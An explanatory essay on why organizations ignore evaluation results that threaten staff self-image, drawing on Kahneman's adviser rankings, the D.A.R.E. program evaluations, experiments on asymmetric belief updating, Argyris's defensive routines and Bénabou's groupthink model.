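# Why organizations ignore evaluation results that threaten their staff's self-image

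## What counts as ignoring an evaluation

Schools, hospitals, firms and government agencies test their own work, and many change nothing when the result is bad. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, mention a nineteenth-century survey of Boston pupils that ended after two years because nobody used the results. Money, routine and honest doubt about the test can explain this. Another possible explanation is that people who take pride in a method find it hard to accept that it does not work.

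The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes what looked like a case of this in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011). A firm that advised very wealthy clients had invited him to give a talk, and he asked for data to prepare it. He received a spreadsheet with the investment results of some 25 unnamed advisers for eight consecutive years. Those results largely determined the advisers' yearly bonuses. Kahneman ranked the advisers within each year and checked whether the same people kept coming out near the top.

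He computed the correlation between the advisers' rankings for each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight years. A correlation of 1 would mean that the advisers finished in the same order in both years, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their order in one year did not help predict their order in the other. The 28 correlations averaged .01.

One pair of years would have proved little, because with only 25 people, luck alone often moves a correlation .2 above or below zero. If only luck separated the advisers, the average of 28 correlations would rarely be more than about .08 from zero, so even a weak tendency for the same people to do well each year would probably have been visible. The result means that the bonuses had no lasting differences in skill to reward, though the advisers may still have had skill, since 25 equally good stock pickers would also produce a correlation near zero.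 Kahneman's point covered only building portfolios, not the advisers' other work for clients.

The evening before the talk, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler had dinner with some of the executives who set the bonuses and asked them to guess the average correlation. The executives smiled and said "not very high", but none of them expected zero. Kahneman and Thaler then told them that the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill. Nobody seemed to disbelieve it, and dinner went on. The advisers heard the finding the next morning and reacted just as blandly. Later, one of the executives drove Kahneman to the airport and told him, a little defensively, that he had done well at the firm and nobody could take that away from him.

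Kahneman's explanation is that people do not absorb facts that "threaten people's livelihood and self-esteem". This is a plausible reading of his anecdote, but although he wrote that he was "quite sure" the firm had swept the findings under the rug, he does not describe going back to check. His explanation also combines two causes. An adviser might let the subject drop to protect his bonus, or just because he hated to hear that his rank was luck, and at this firm the same people stood to lose both money and pride. Kahneman adds that people ignore statistics that conflict with their own experience, which could happen even when neither is at stake.

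### The terms

Testing has its own vocabulary, and some of the words mean less, or more, than they do in ordinary speech.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A systematic test of whether a person, program, method or model does what people claim for it | Researchers compare drug use among pupils who took a prevention course and pupils who did not |
| Validity | The degree to which evidence supports what people take a score or judgment to mean | An adviser's return is a fact, but reading it as a sign of skill requires evidence |
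| Construct validity | Whether a test measures the quality in its name | An arithmetic test made up of long word problems partly measures reading |
| Predictive validity | How well a score or judgment forecasts a later outcome, usually given as a correlation | Kahneman's own forecasts, as a young Israeli army psychologist, of who would do well in officer training were barely better than guesses |
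| Reliability | The share of variation in a score that reflects real differences and not noise | A bathroom scale that gives one person three different weights in a minute has low reliability |
| Uptake | A change in a decision or practice that happens because of an evaluation result | A school district drops a course after an official reads about the trials |
| Shelving | Receiving a result and leaving the practice it concerns unchanged | A clinic reads that a treatment does not help and prescribes it as often as before |

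Reliability limits validity, because noise cannot predict anything. The year-to-year correlation between the advisers' rankings is an estimate of the rankings' reliability. It was only .01, so almost nothing in a single year's ranking reflected a lasting difference between advisers. The ranking therefore could not have been a valid measure of who was the better investor, whatever the firm believed it meant.

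A result poses a self-image threat when it implies that its readers are less competent or less good than they believe. How far the threat spreads depends on whether the bad news is about a person, a method or the test itself.

### Bad news about a person, a method or a test

When an evaluation shows that one adviser or surgeon performs badly, it hurts that person. Colleagues can believe the result without thinking less of themselves, and some of them look better by comparison. The organization also knows it can retrain the person, move them or let them go.

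Evidence that a method does not work discredits everyone who uses it. If choosing stocks by professional judgment produces no lasting differences between advisers, the finding discredits the top-ranked adviser as much as the bottom-ranked one, and perhaps more, because the top-ranked adviser took the rank as proof of ability. Managers have often risen by using the same method. When they have, the result also discredits the people with the power to act on it, and there may be no unaffected colleague to argue for doing so. The executive's remark on the way to the airport fits this pattern, since he responded to a statistic about a ranking by defending his own career.

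People react in more mixed ways to evidence that a test is invalid. It relieves those who scored badly and embarrasses those who scored well, built the test or used it to manage others. Kahneman's finding is partly evidence of this kind, because it undermined the firm's bonus measure as well as its stock picking. People also naturally respond to other bad results by claiming that the test is invalid. They are sometimes right, so someone who attacks a test is not necessarily ignoring it.

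### Forms that ignoring takes

An organization can avoid a result by never commissioning an evaluation. If it does commission one, it can keep the result private, dispute it, accept it and change nothing, or change the measure of success afterwards.

Programs often go unevaluated. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed a sample of federal managers for *Program Evaluation* (2017). Forty percent knew of an evaluation completed in the past five years for any program or project they had been involved in, 18 percent said there had been none, and 39 percent did not know. GAO concluded that the lack of evaluations may be the greatest barrier to anyone learning from them. The figures don't show why evaluations were missing, and cost could be one reason.

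Organizations also commonly keep evaluation results private. In *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices 2020*, Beer, Lopez and colleagues (2020) asked senior evaluation staff at large charitable foundations who sees their findings. A quarter never shared them with the general public, and 6 percent did so very often. A foundation can still act on a finding it keeps private, but outsiders who might have pressed it to act won't know about the finding.

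The other forms all appear in the history of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), a program that sends police officers into schools to teach children to refuse drugs. It began in Los Angeles in 1983. Berman and Fox (2009), in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*, count more than 30 evaluations that found negligible long-term effects on teenage drug use. About 75 percent of US school districts were teaching the program anyway.

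The first large confrontation came in 1993, when the federally funded Research Triangle Institute presented preliminary results from its study of D.A.R.E., which showed no reduction in drug use. According to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001), D.A.R.E. publicly attacked the study and lobbied the Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, to quash it. The agency declined to endorse the report, saying that it was following its peer reviewers and not giving way to pressure. A public health journal published the study in 1994.

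D.A.R.E. then made a habit of disputing the findings. In 1998 Dennis Rosenbaum of the University of Illinois at Chicago released a six-year study of 1,798 pupils in which the program was associated with slightly higher drug use among suburban teenagers. Rosenbaum, who was no longer a neutral party, wrote that D.A.R.E. had used lawyers to sue or threaten its critics. The episode is relevant to self-image because Jim McGiveney, a regional director of D.A.R.E. America, told Berman and Fox that he could understand why the organization's head, Glenn Levant, was so defensive, "because D.A.R.E. was his baby". Levant had built the organization up from small beginnings and also ran it, so here too both pride and self-interest were reasons to defend the program.

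The school districts had less of either at stake, and many of them kept the program anyway. Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor who studied how governments use research, at first assumed that they didn't know about the negative findings. *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005) reports on her team's visits to 16 districts in four states, eight with D.A.R.E. and eight without. Almost everyone the team interviewed knew of the findings, and some had cut the stories out of newspapers. Six districts had dropped the program in the preceding few years, and the findings played a part each time. One official who had kept it, a Massachusetts school board member, thought it "silly" to expect one course to lower drug use by itself, and many others believed that their local version was better than the ones in the studies. Weiss attributed the decisions to a mixture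 of "rationality and rationalization".

Some officials also stopped judging D.A.R.E. by its official goal of reducing drug use and pointed instead to the good relations it built between police officers and children. This need not be an evasion. Police chiefs valued their ties with the schools, and after the Columbine shootings D.A.R.E. officers helped reassure pupils at a nearby high school that it was safe to go back. But Rosenbaum's study had covered pupils' attitudes to the police, and the improvement wore off within a year or two, along with the program's other benefits. A district can fairly judge the course on trust in the police if it adopted the course for that purpose, but if it adopted the course to cut drug use and cited trust only after the trials, it has changed its standard.

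### What counts as use

Whether an evaluation result had an effect depends on how broadly one defines "effect". Researchers usually distinguish three types of use: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) credits this scheme to Weiss and to Sandra Nutley and Huw Davies, and also lists imposed use, where an outside body requires it. Alkin and King trace the terms "instrumental" and "conceptual" to Robert Rich and "symbolic" to Karin Knorr, both writing in 1977. Weiss developed the idea of conceptual use that same year under the name "enlightenment".

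Instrumental use means that a finding directly shapes a decision, as when one Illinois district dropped D.A.R.E. after its health coordinator saw a critical magazine article. Conceptual use means that a finding changes how people think about a problem without leading to any particular act, as when an official stops expecting a school course to lower drug use. Symbolic use means citing a finding to justify a position someone already holds. These categories overlap in practice. In one Massachusetts town, a persistent local critic used the evaluations to persuade the governing board to end D.A.R.E. over the school superintendent's objections. The critic's use was symbolic, although the findings may well have directly shaped the board's decision.

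Uptake, as defined in the table above, is close to instrumental use, which is a strict standard. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, Weiss told fellow evaluators that the results of one study rarely change the program it examined. Staff, administrators and clients are comfortable with things as they are, she said, and the main users tend to be people higher up, at other sites or planning something similar. She also observed that many decisions build up from small steps in different offices, without anyone formally choosing. In an organization like that, an observer will not find a moment when someone rejected the evaluation.

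Weiss and another evaluator, Michael Patton, disagreed that same year about how often evaluations are used. Much of the disagreement arose because they defined use differently and studied different settings. Weiss looked for cases where the evaluation was the only or overriding basis for a decision, and she mostly studied large public agencies. Patton also counted weaker influence as use, and he worked with small local programs, where fewer people have to agree.

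A 2016 study of the US foreign aid agency, USAID, looked at how its evaluations were used. According to *USAID Evaluations at Five*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, 93 percent of the sampled evaluations had "stimulated learning" and 71 percent had helped to design or modify a project. So 29 percent changed no project, and most of those (at least 22 percent of the sample) had still stimulated learning. The true share without uptake may be higher, because USAID's own summary describes the 71 percent as used to "support and/or modify" its work, and supporting a project can mean defending it. Neither account separates welcome results from unwelcome ones.

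When GAO asked federal managers in 2013 about barriers to using evaluations, they did not rate difficulty accepting unexpected findings as a significant one, according to GAO's summary. This is only weak evidence against the self-image explanation, because the managers were reporting on themselves, and a manager who has found a satisfying reason to dismiss a finding will not remember having had difficulty accepting it.

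## How professionals explain away a result that reflects on them

People who explain away a bad result may sincerely believe they judged it on its merits. Psychologists use the term self-enhancement for the general tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep one's view of oneself favorable. *Self-Enhancement and Learning from Performance Feedback* (Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia, 2012) applies the idea to organizations and explains why a bad result may not bother the person responsible for it.

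### Changing the standard after the result

Jordan and Audia started from Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 theory of how firms learn, in which managers compare results with a target and look for improvements when the results fall short. Jordan and Audia argued that this theory leaves out the fact that a low result also reflects on whoever was in charge.

In one model, a low result on something a manager is responsible for threatens the manager's self-image, which gives the manager a motive to see the result as acceptable. The number is usually hard to change, so the manager revises the standard for judging it, which is much easier. Having revised the standard after seeing the result, the manager concludes that performance was satisfactory and has no reason to look for improvements.

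Suppose the head of training at a bank has designed a sales course. The bank gives the course to half its branches, chosen at random, and a year later those branches have sold no more than the others. Jordan and Audia describe three ways to make such a result look better:

- **Reordering goals.** The head of training decides that staff morale, which rose, always mattered more than sales. Some school officials did something similar when they began to judge D.A.R.E. by pupils' relations with the police.
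- **Restating the goal more abstractly.** The course now exists to build a customer-focused culture. Almost any sales figure is compatible with that, because nobody has said how to measure it.
- **Comparing with an imagined worse outcome.** The head of training says that sales would have fallen without the course.

The bank's trial rules out the last of these, because the untrained branches show what happens without the course. Most performance figures have no comparison group, so claims about what would have happened otherwise are hard to refute. A good trial may not rule out the other two revisions. They can also be reasonable, since people do learn from experience that they were pursuing the wrong goal. An evasion is easier to spot if someone wrote down the goal beforehand.

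Jordan and Audia expected some people to self-enhance more than others. Narcissists care more about keeping a flattering view of themselves, and people who think ability is fixed see failure as proof of a permanent defect. They also expected self-enhancement to be more common when the audience has power over the manager's future, and when the manager is accountable only for outcomes. Complex tasks give a manager more goals to choose from, and a manager who controls the information can decide which ones other people hear about.

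These predictions came from earlier research, and the article did not test them. Answering to powerful people and being judged on outcomes would also give a manager reason to make excuses in public while accepting the result in private. Excuses in a meeting are therefore poor evidence of what someone believes, and researchers have turned to experiments that pay people for stating their beliefs accurately.

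### How much a bad result should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can show when someone has reacted too little. Suppose the head of training is 80 percent sure that the course works, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a null result, meaning a trial that finds no effect, is four times as likely if the course doesn't work as if it does. Each null result then divides the odds by 4, so they are even after one and 1 to 16 after three, which is about a 6 percent chance that the course works.

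Someone who gives each result half its proper weight changes the logarithm of their odds by half as much as they should. For example, when a result should divide the odds by 4, they divide them by 2.

| Null results so far | Belief with full weight | Belief with half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

After three failed trials, the half-weight reader still gives the course a one-in-three chance of working, which may be enough to keep a cheap course going. This reader's estimate would fall to 6 percent only after six failed trials in total.

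People who give results half weight may have reasons other than self-protection. Someone who thinks the trials were poorly run, and that a null result is only twice as likely if the course doesn't work as if it does, will arrive at the same numbers. Some people are slow to respond to any news, good or bad, which economists call conservatism. A better sign of self-protection is asymmetry, or giving more weight to good news than to bad.

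Mixed evidence is misleading when readers give favorable results more weight than unfavorable ones. For a reader whose belief starts at 0.80, a favorable trial and an equally strong null result should cancel out. If the reader gives the null result only half weight, the belief rises to 0.89.

### Good and bad news about oneself

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), David Eil and Justin Rao tested whether people respond differently to good and bad news about themselves. They ranked participants by IQ test score and by how attractive other participants found them. Participants then learned, several times, whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of the group, and each time restated their beliefs about their own rank. After good news, their beliefs moved roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. After bad news, their beliefs changed erratically, with little relation to how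 strong the news was, and they became less willing to learn their true rank. In a control task unrelated to their personal qualities, participants responded to good and bad news in the same way.

Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, also found that people gave substantially more weight to positive than to negative feedback about their own ability, and that they responded too little to feedback of either kind. Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment that did not involve participants' egos.

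Later experiments have often failed to find the asymmetry. In *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) gave 297 students in Denmark three short tests, of pattern recognition, language and arithmetic. After each test, a computer drew six balls from an urn and showed them to the student. If the student had scored in the top half of a group of eight, 70 percent of the balls in the urn were black. Otherwise, 70 percent were red. A black ball was therefore good news, but not proof of a top-half score. The students restated their chances of being in the top half after every ball, 18 times in all.

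Overall, the students gave good news about 36 percent of its proper weight and bad news about 25 percent. But about a tenth of the updates went in the wrong direction, and this happened about twice as often after bad news. When Buser and colleagues left out every test on which a student had made such a mistake, both kinds of news received about 40 percent of their proper weight. Some of the mistakes may have been self-serving, as the researchers suspect, but students who updated in the right direction updated too little after good and bad news alike. If the head of training did the same, the three null results would lower the belief only to about 0.43.

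The students were somewhat slower still on tests of skills they considered important for their own field of study, though the difference was only marginally significant. That fits a milder version of the self-image explanation, in which people who start with a high opinion of their ability can protect it by reacting little to any news.

Buser and colleagues list four other experiments with similar designs that found no asymmetry, and in two of them people tended to give more weight to bad news. Not all of these concerned people's own abilities, but Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, describes the evidence as mixed even for beliefs about oneself. However, Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a strong asymmetry, using a new control condition to separate it from ordinary mistakes.

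The asymmetry is harder to find when the news is not about the person receiving it. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, found none when only money was at stake. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024), more than 1,500 people received news about matters such as cancer survival and infant mortality, and on average they did not trust good news more than bad. General wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain the results of the studies that did find the asymmetry.

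### When people expect to learn the truth

Whether people expect to be proved wrong may partly explain the conflicting results. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution*, argued that people enjoy a flattering belief less when they are about to learn the truth. He gave 200 students an IQ test and then partial information about their rank in a group of four. He told half that they would learn their true rank at the end of the session and the other half that they never would.

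The students who expected never to find out gave good news about 67 percent of its proper weight and bad news only about 8 percent. For those who expected to find out, the figures were 53 percent for good news and 65 percent for bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Drobner also asked the students how important the qualities measured by an IQ test were for success in their studies and at work. Among students who would never learn their rank, those who had received good news rated these qualities about one point more important on a seven-point scale than those who had received bad news. There was no clear difference among students who would learn their rank. *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* also reports that people who received more bad signals played down the task's relevance to their egos. This is close to Jordan and Audia's reordering of goals,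 since people made the result less threatening by deciding that the test mattered less.

Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reran Drobner's analysis from the original data and found no coding errors. When they excluded students who had made basic errors in updating their beliefs, several of the main estimates lost statistical significance. There were only 50 students for each combination of condition and type of news, so dropping some of them left little data. Drobner's result is promising, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

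If Drobner is right, it matters how soon professionals find out they were wrong. A store manager sees sales figures every quarter, but an interviewer rarely learns how the rejected candidates would have done, and a teacher doesn't see how the same pupils would have learned from another method. Interviewers and teachers can therefore go on believing in their methods without ever seeing them clearly refuted.

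Professionals can also choose how to explain a null result, which may mean that the method failed or that the researchers ran the trial badly. Qiao tested a simplified version of this problem, in which participants saw a colored ball that could have come from either of two carts, and the color meant different things depending on the cart. Most people considered both possibilities, but about 17 percent relied on whichever cart fitted the ball better. When one answer was worth more money, people who relied on a single explanation shifted their beliefs toward that answer by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points among those who weighed both. The experiment suggests that a person who settles on one explanation has more room to pick a convenient one, but the motive was money, so it does not show that pride works the same way.

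### Misremembering past results

Hour-long experiments can't show why people would stay overconfident after years of feedback. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) studied this at a chain of food and beverage stores. The company ranked its store managers every quarter, paid bonuses by rank and held parties for the best performers. Each manager received the complete ranking and discussed it with a superior. Unlike the advisers' rankings that Kahneman examined, these rankings were informative, since 43 percent of managers in the top fifth were there again the next quarter and only 5 percent fell to the bottom fifth.

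In late 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. They promised to keep the answers secret from the company, so managers had little reason to boast.

A manager who expects to do well and then does badly may only have been unlucky. The researchers therefore compared the managers' predictions with those of a statistical model based on each manager's results from eight earlier quarters. Only 77 managers had long enough records. Of these, 48 percent predicted a better result than the model did and 21 percent a worse one. Managers with more than two years in the job were no better at predicting their results than newer ones.

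The researchers also asked the managers to recall their rank from two quarters earlier, which they had learned roughly two months before. Fifty-six percent remembered a rank more than ten places better than the real one, and 24 percent remembered one more than ten places worse. The top performers remembered accurately. Lower-ranked managers made errors more often, mostly in their own favor, and those with flattering memories were more likely to be overconfident about the next quarter.

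This pattern fits the idea that people misremember in order to think well of themselves, since ordinary forgetting should produce errors in both directions, at least in the middle of the ranking. The managers also remembered most accurately a score that depended on a group of stores, which reflected less on them personally. But Huffman and colleagues did not manipulate the managers' memories, and they do not rule out other causes, such as general errors in learning from feedback. Remembered and actual ranks also correlated at 0.71, so the managers' actual ranks still limited what they could believe.

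The overconfident managers performed no worse than the rest. They hired fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment on management style, gave employees less discretion. Their overconfidence may have had benefits that offset its harms, or it may have been too small to matter much for running a store.

*Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Walters and Fernbach, 2021) reports similar errors among private investors. In one study, 411 investors recalled the returns on the two investments that had affected their portfolios most that year, then looked them up. For one of the two, the average return was 40.6 percent from memory and 33.5 percent on their statements. In a later experiment, some investors reported their trades from memory and others looked them up first. Those who looked them up were less overconfident and less inclined to trade often.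 This supports the idea that flattering memories cause some of the overconfidence, and it suggests that showing people their past record before they make a forecast could be an easy remedy.

### Reactions to feedback and rankings at work

If bad news about oneself were the main obstacle to learning, negative feedback should do more harm than positive feedback. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi tested this in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), a meta-analysis that combined 607 estimates from many studies, based on 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

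Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain the difference. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention away from the task and toward themselves, which both praise and criticism can do. This supports part of the self-image explanation but goes against the simple view that people learn from good news and reject bad news. The finding also concerns performance rather than belief, since someone can accept a criticism completely and still do worse because they are discouraged.

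In *Members' Responses to Organizational Identity Threats* (1996), Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer reported responses closer to the revisions that Jordan and Audia describe. They studied eight American business schools that *Business Week* had ranked in its top 20. Members still felt threatened when the ranking placed their school lower than they thought it deserved or overlooked qualities they considered central to it. They responded by emphasizing other qualities and comparing their school with a different group of schools, against which it looked better.

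The members had a point, because a magazine's ranking may not measure what makes a school good. But a school whose members dispute a ranking in conversation can still try to improve its position, particularly when applicants and recruiters read the ranking. *Being Good Versus Looking Good* (Dennis Gioia and Kevin Corley, 2002) describes business schools working hard to do this.

An organization can also keep a program that most of its staff no longer believe in, or drop one they still admire. The laboratory experiments measure one person's belief about their own score on a short test. None of the participants had spent twenty years using the method under evaluation, and none had colleagues who could challenge a bad excuse or suggest a better one. The experimenters also told participants how reliable the signals were, whereas a professional reading a study has to judge its reliability. The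 experiments show that people can underreact to evidence when their self-image is at stake, but not how often this is why an organization shelves a finding.

### Process accountability

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews research on how having to justify oneself affects judgment. People who must justify something they have already committed to tend to defend it. Accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they learn of it before forming an opinion, don't know what the audience wants to hear, and expect the audience to be well informed and interested in how they reached their conclusion. Having to answer for how one made a decision is called process accountability.

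In Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), students invested in one of two products and then learned that their choice had done badly. Students who expected to be judged on the quality of their decision-making put less additional money into the failing product. In the bank example, this would mean asking the head of training to explain how he or she had weighed the trial, without making the job depend on the course succeeding.

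But process accountability does not always improve judgment. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability during a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge.

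The two studies put people in different situations. The forecasters were scored on many separate questions and had no failing project to rescue, so they could benefit from being judged on results. Simonson and Staw's students had already made a bad choice and had a reason to justify it. Process accountability looks more useful in the students' situation, though a manager could also learn to produce good-looking paperwork for a decision he had already made.

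### Self-affirmation

A different approach is to make the bad news less threatening. In a self-affirmation exercise, people write about a value that matters to them, such as friendship or religion, before they receive the news. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people mainly want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so reminding them of one strength should make it easier for them to admit a failing elsewhere.

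Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele tested this in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000). They took people with firm views on matters such as capital punishment and gave them evidence against those views. Participants who had first affirmed an unrelated value found the evidence more convincing than those who had not.

Later results have been weaker. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health studies, Tracy Epton and colleagues found that self-affirmation made people more accepting of health messages by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, a small effect. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together experiments by several research teams in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022). The teams used different exercises and measured different political attitudes and beliefs, and consistently found little effect. Results are also uneven in schools, where self-affirmation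 is used to raise the grades of pupils who face negative stereotypes. Paul Hanselman and colleagues (2017) repeated a large trial in the same school district and could not reproduce the benefit seen in the first group of pupils.

What people affirm may also matter. Niro Sivanathan and colleagues, in *The Promise and Peril of Self-Affirmation in De-escalation of Commitment* (2008), studied people who had made an investment decision that turned out badly. Participants were less likely to put more money into the investment after affirming a value unrelated to the decision, but more likely to after affirming a relevant skill, such as their ability to make good choices. A manager who tries to soften a bad evaluation by first praising the staff's professional judgment may therefore make them more attached to the method that failed.

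## How a whole organization comes to share the denial

When a professional explains away a bad result, colleagues could usually object, but they often have the same reasons to ignore it. The Harvard professor Chris Argyris thought that people at work protect themselves and one another from embarrassment so habitually that they stop noticing they do it. Researchers call these habits defensive routines.

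### Defensive routines

Argyris spent 15 years studying management consultants, most of whom had MBAs from top business schools and had rarely failed at anything. His *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) describes a meeting at a leading firm about a project that had gone fairly well, though the team's manager and some of its members thought it could have gone better. The manager invited an outside consultant whom the team trusted, recorded the discussion and spent about three hours answering criticism of his own conduct. When he then asked what mistakes the team members might have made, they blamed their managers and the clients. Their best suggestion was to "promise less" next time.

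At another firm, consultants helped design a new system of performance ratings and generally liked it. Then managers rated six people below standard, failed to get them to improve and dismissed them. About a dozen others complained angrily. At two long meetings, consultants told the chief executive that the ratings were subjective, that the firm was hiding money trouble and that a company devoted to learning should have taught the six to do better. He kept asking for evidence, and they repeated the accusations without giving any. They had turned against the whole rating system because of its results for six colleagues. They may have been protecting their pride, or they may have feared losing their own jobs.

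Argyris also tried to explain how a subject drops out of conversation. In *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning* (1982), he describes a large professional firm whose top executives agreed that partners should speak more candidly about mediocre work. The executives wrote out conversations they might have, with their unspoken thoughts in a separate column. About half tried to follow the policy. The other half hinted at their criticisms through leading questions and denied doing so. One senior executive then realized that subordinates must have noticed the difference between the policy and the behavior, but nobody had mentioned it.

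A subordinate who mentions a threatening evaluation result embarrasses the boss, so the subject becomes undiscussable. The subordinate can't ask why nobody discusses it either, because the answer would bring up the subject. As Argyris put it, the "undiscussability is itself undiscussable". An evaluation can be ignored this way without anyone rejecting it. Argyris mentions a company where managers at all levels softened their reports to avoid upsetting the people at the top. Lower-level managers knew about a multimillion-dollar error several years before it led the company to close major facilities.

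Some defensive routines protect people from having to defend their decisions, rather than protecting their pride in their work. The Systems Thinker's *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning* describes managers who told employees that the budget had no money for raises. The employees repeated this to the chief executive, who replied that no budget for raises existed. The managers had been guessing at an unofficial budget and blaming it for their own decisions.

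The evidence behind Argyris's theory is weak. Much of it is anecdotes from unnamed firms. His largest body of data comes from a seminar exercise with 27 groups, just under 1,000 people. Participants read what a manager had said to an older employee about the employee's poor performance, and criticized the manager for being blunt and not listening. They then wrote what they would say to the manager, and treated him much as he had treated the employee. Argyris interpreted the answers himself, had no comparison group and partly guessed how the manager would have felt. He also tended to count disagreement as confirmation, so interviews could hardly refute his theory. When consultants objected to his account of their reasoning, he wrote, they "almost always inadvertently confirmed" it.

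Auqui Caceres and Furlan (2023), in *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts*, reviewed 128 studies of double-loop learning, Argyris's term for questioning one's assumptions as well as correcting one's errors. They concluded that the idea is widely cited but has had only a superficial impact on research and practice. Yang, Secchi and Homberg (2026), in *Measuring defensive routines*, developed a questionnaire for public organizations, and the working paper *Ready or Not* includes defensive routines in a survey of 4,591 people at 255 organizations. Such surveys record how people perceive their workplace, so they could show where defensive routines are common, but not whether those organizations shelve more findings.

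### When denial is contagious

Argyris described what shared denial looks like, but not when it spreads or dies out. The economist Roland Bénabou derived an answer mathematically in *Groupthink* (2013). He took his title from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used the word in 1972 for the way members of close-knit policymaking groups persuade each other to make disastrous decisions.

In the model, a group works on a joint project and everyone sees the same news about it. The news is good with probability q, in which case the project is worth θH. Otherwise it is bad and the project is worth θL. Each person then decides whether to keep working, which costs c, and later receives

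payoff = θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × colleagues' average work]

Here θ is the project's actual value, and work equals 1 for someone who continues and 0 for someone who stops. α is the weight of a person's own work in their payoff, so 1 − α measures how much they depend on their colleagues. The discount factor δ determines how much later payoffs count compared with present ones, and they count equally if δ is 1.

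While people wait for the payoff, they also enjoy expecting a good one or suffer from expecting a bad one, and s is the weight of these feelings. A realist accepts bad news and stops working, while someone in denial remembers the news as good, feels better and keeps working on a project they should abandon. People may make this choice unconsciously, and it can have a small downside, such as the strain of avoiding evidence.

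People who always turn bad news into good can't fool themselves completely. They know that their good impressions prove nothing, so they fall back on the original probability, q. Someone who is usually realistic but turned bad news into good once would be fully convinced.

In the model, denial spreads because colleagues' behavior changes how bad the bad news is. If θL is negative, everyone who keeps working on a bad project adds to a loss that the whole group shares. A person whose colleagues are in denial therefore has more to dread and more reason to avoid the truth. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". Nobody in the model copies colleagues who might know more, because everyone sees the same news.

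Colleagues' denial helps when the work is still worth doing despite the bad news (θL is positive). Suppose a mild recession makes ordinary mortgages less profitable for a bank, but still worth selling. Employees who ignore the recession and keep selling improve everyone else's prospects. This makes the news easier for the others to face, so they are less likely to deny it too. Bénabou calls this useful optimism group morale.

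Denial can be contagious enough to give the same group two stable outcomes. In one, everybody faces bad news because everybody else does. In the other, everybody denies it for the same reason. This is possible when

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right side is the loss that colleagues in denial will inflict on a realist, which is the extra bad news that denial lets a person avoid facing. The left side is the probability of bad news multiplied by the difference in value between a good project and a bad one. It measures how much hope people lose because habitual deniers can't fully trust their own optimism. If the right side is larger, denial is more attractive among deniers than among realists. Some values of s then allow both outcomes, but both are possible in a particular group only if its s is one of those values.

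### A worked example

Suppose the news is good 80 percent of the time (q = 0.8), but bad news has just arrived. A good project is worth 10 and a bad one −10. Working lowers a person's payoff by 1, and denial itself lowers it by a negligible amount. Future payoffs count fully (δ = 1), and feelings about the future count a quarter as much as real payoffs (s = 0.25). People depend heavily on their colleagues (α = 0.2).

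Someone who denies the evaluation result and keeps working loses 1 through effort and later loses 2 through their own contribution to the damage. Denial therefore leaves them 3 worse off, whatever their colleagues do.

If the colleagues are realists, they stop working, and a person who also faces the facts expects a payoff of 0. By denying the news, that person could look forward to a payoff of 10, which is worth 2.5 in good feeling. This is less than 3, so the person is better off facing the facts.

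If the colleagues are in denial, a realist knows that they will cause a loss of 8, and dreading it counts as −2. A person who joins the denial believes the project has an 80 percent chance of being good, so they expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is worth 1.5. The gain from −2 to 1.5 is 3.5, which is more than 3, so denial is better, although everyone ends up with a loss of 10 and has wasted the effort.

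With δ = 1 and a negligible cost of denial, realism is stable when s is at most (c − αθL)/θH, and denial is stable when s is at least (c − αθL)/[αθL + q(θH − θL)]. The table compares the group above with one whose members depend mostly on their own work.

| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on denial | 3 | 9 |
| Gain in feeling if colleagues are realists | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gain in feeling if colleagues are in denial | 3.5 | 2.0 |
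| Realism is stable if s is at most | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Denial is stable if s is at least | 0.21 | 1.13 |
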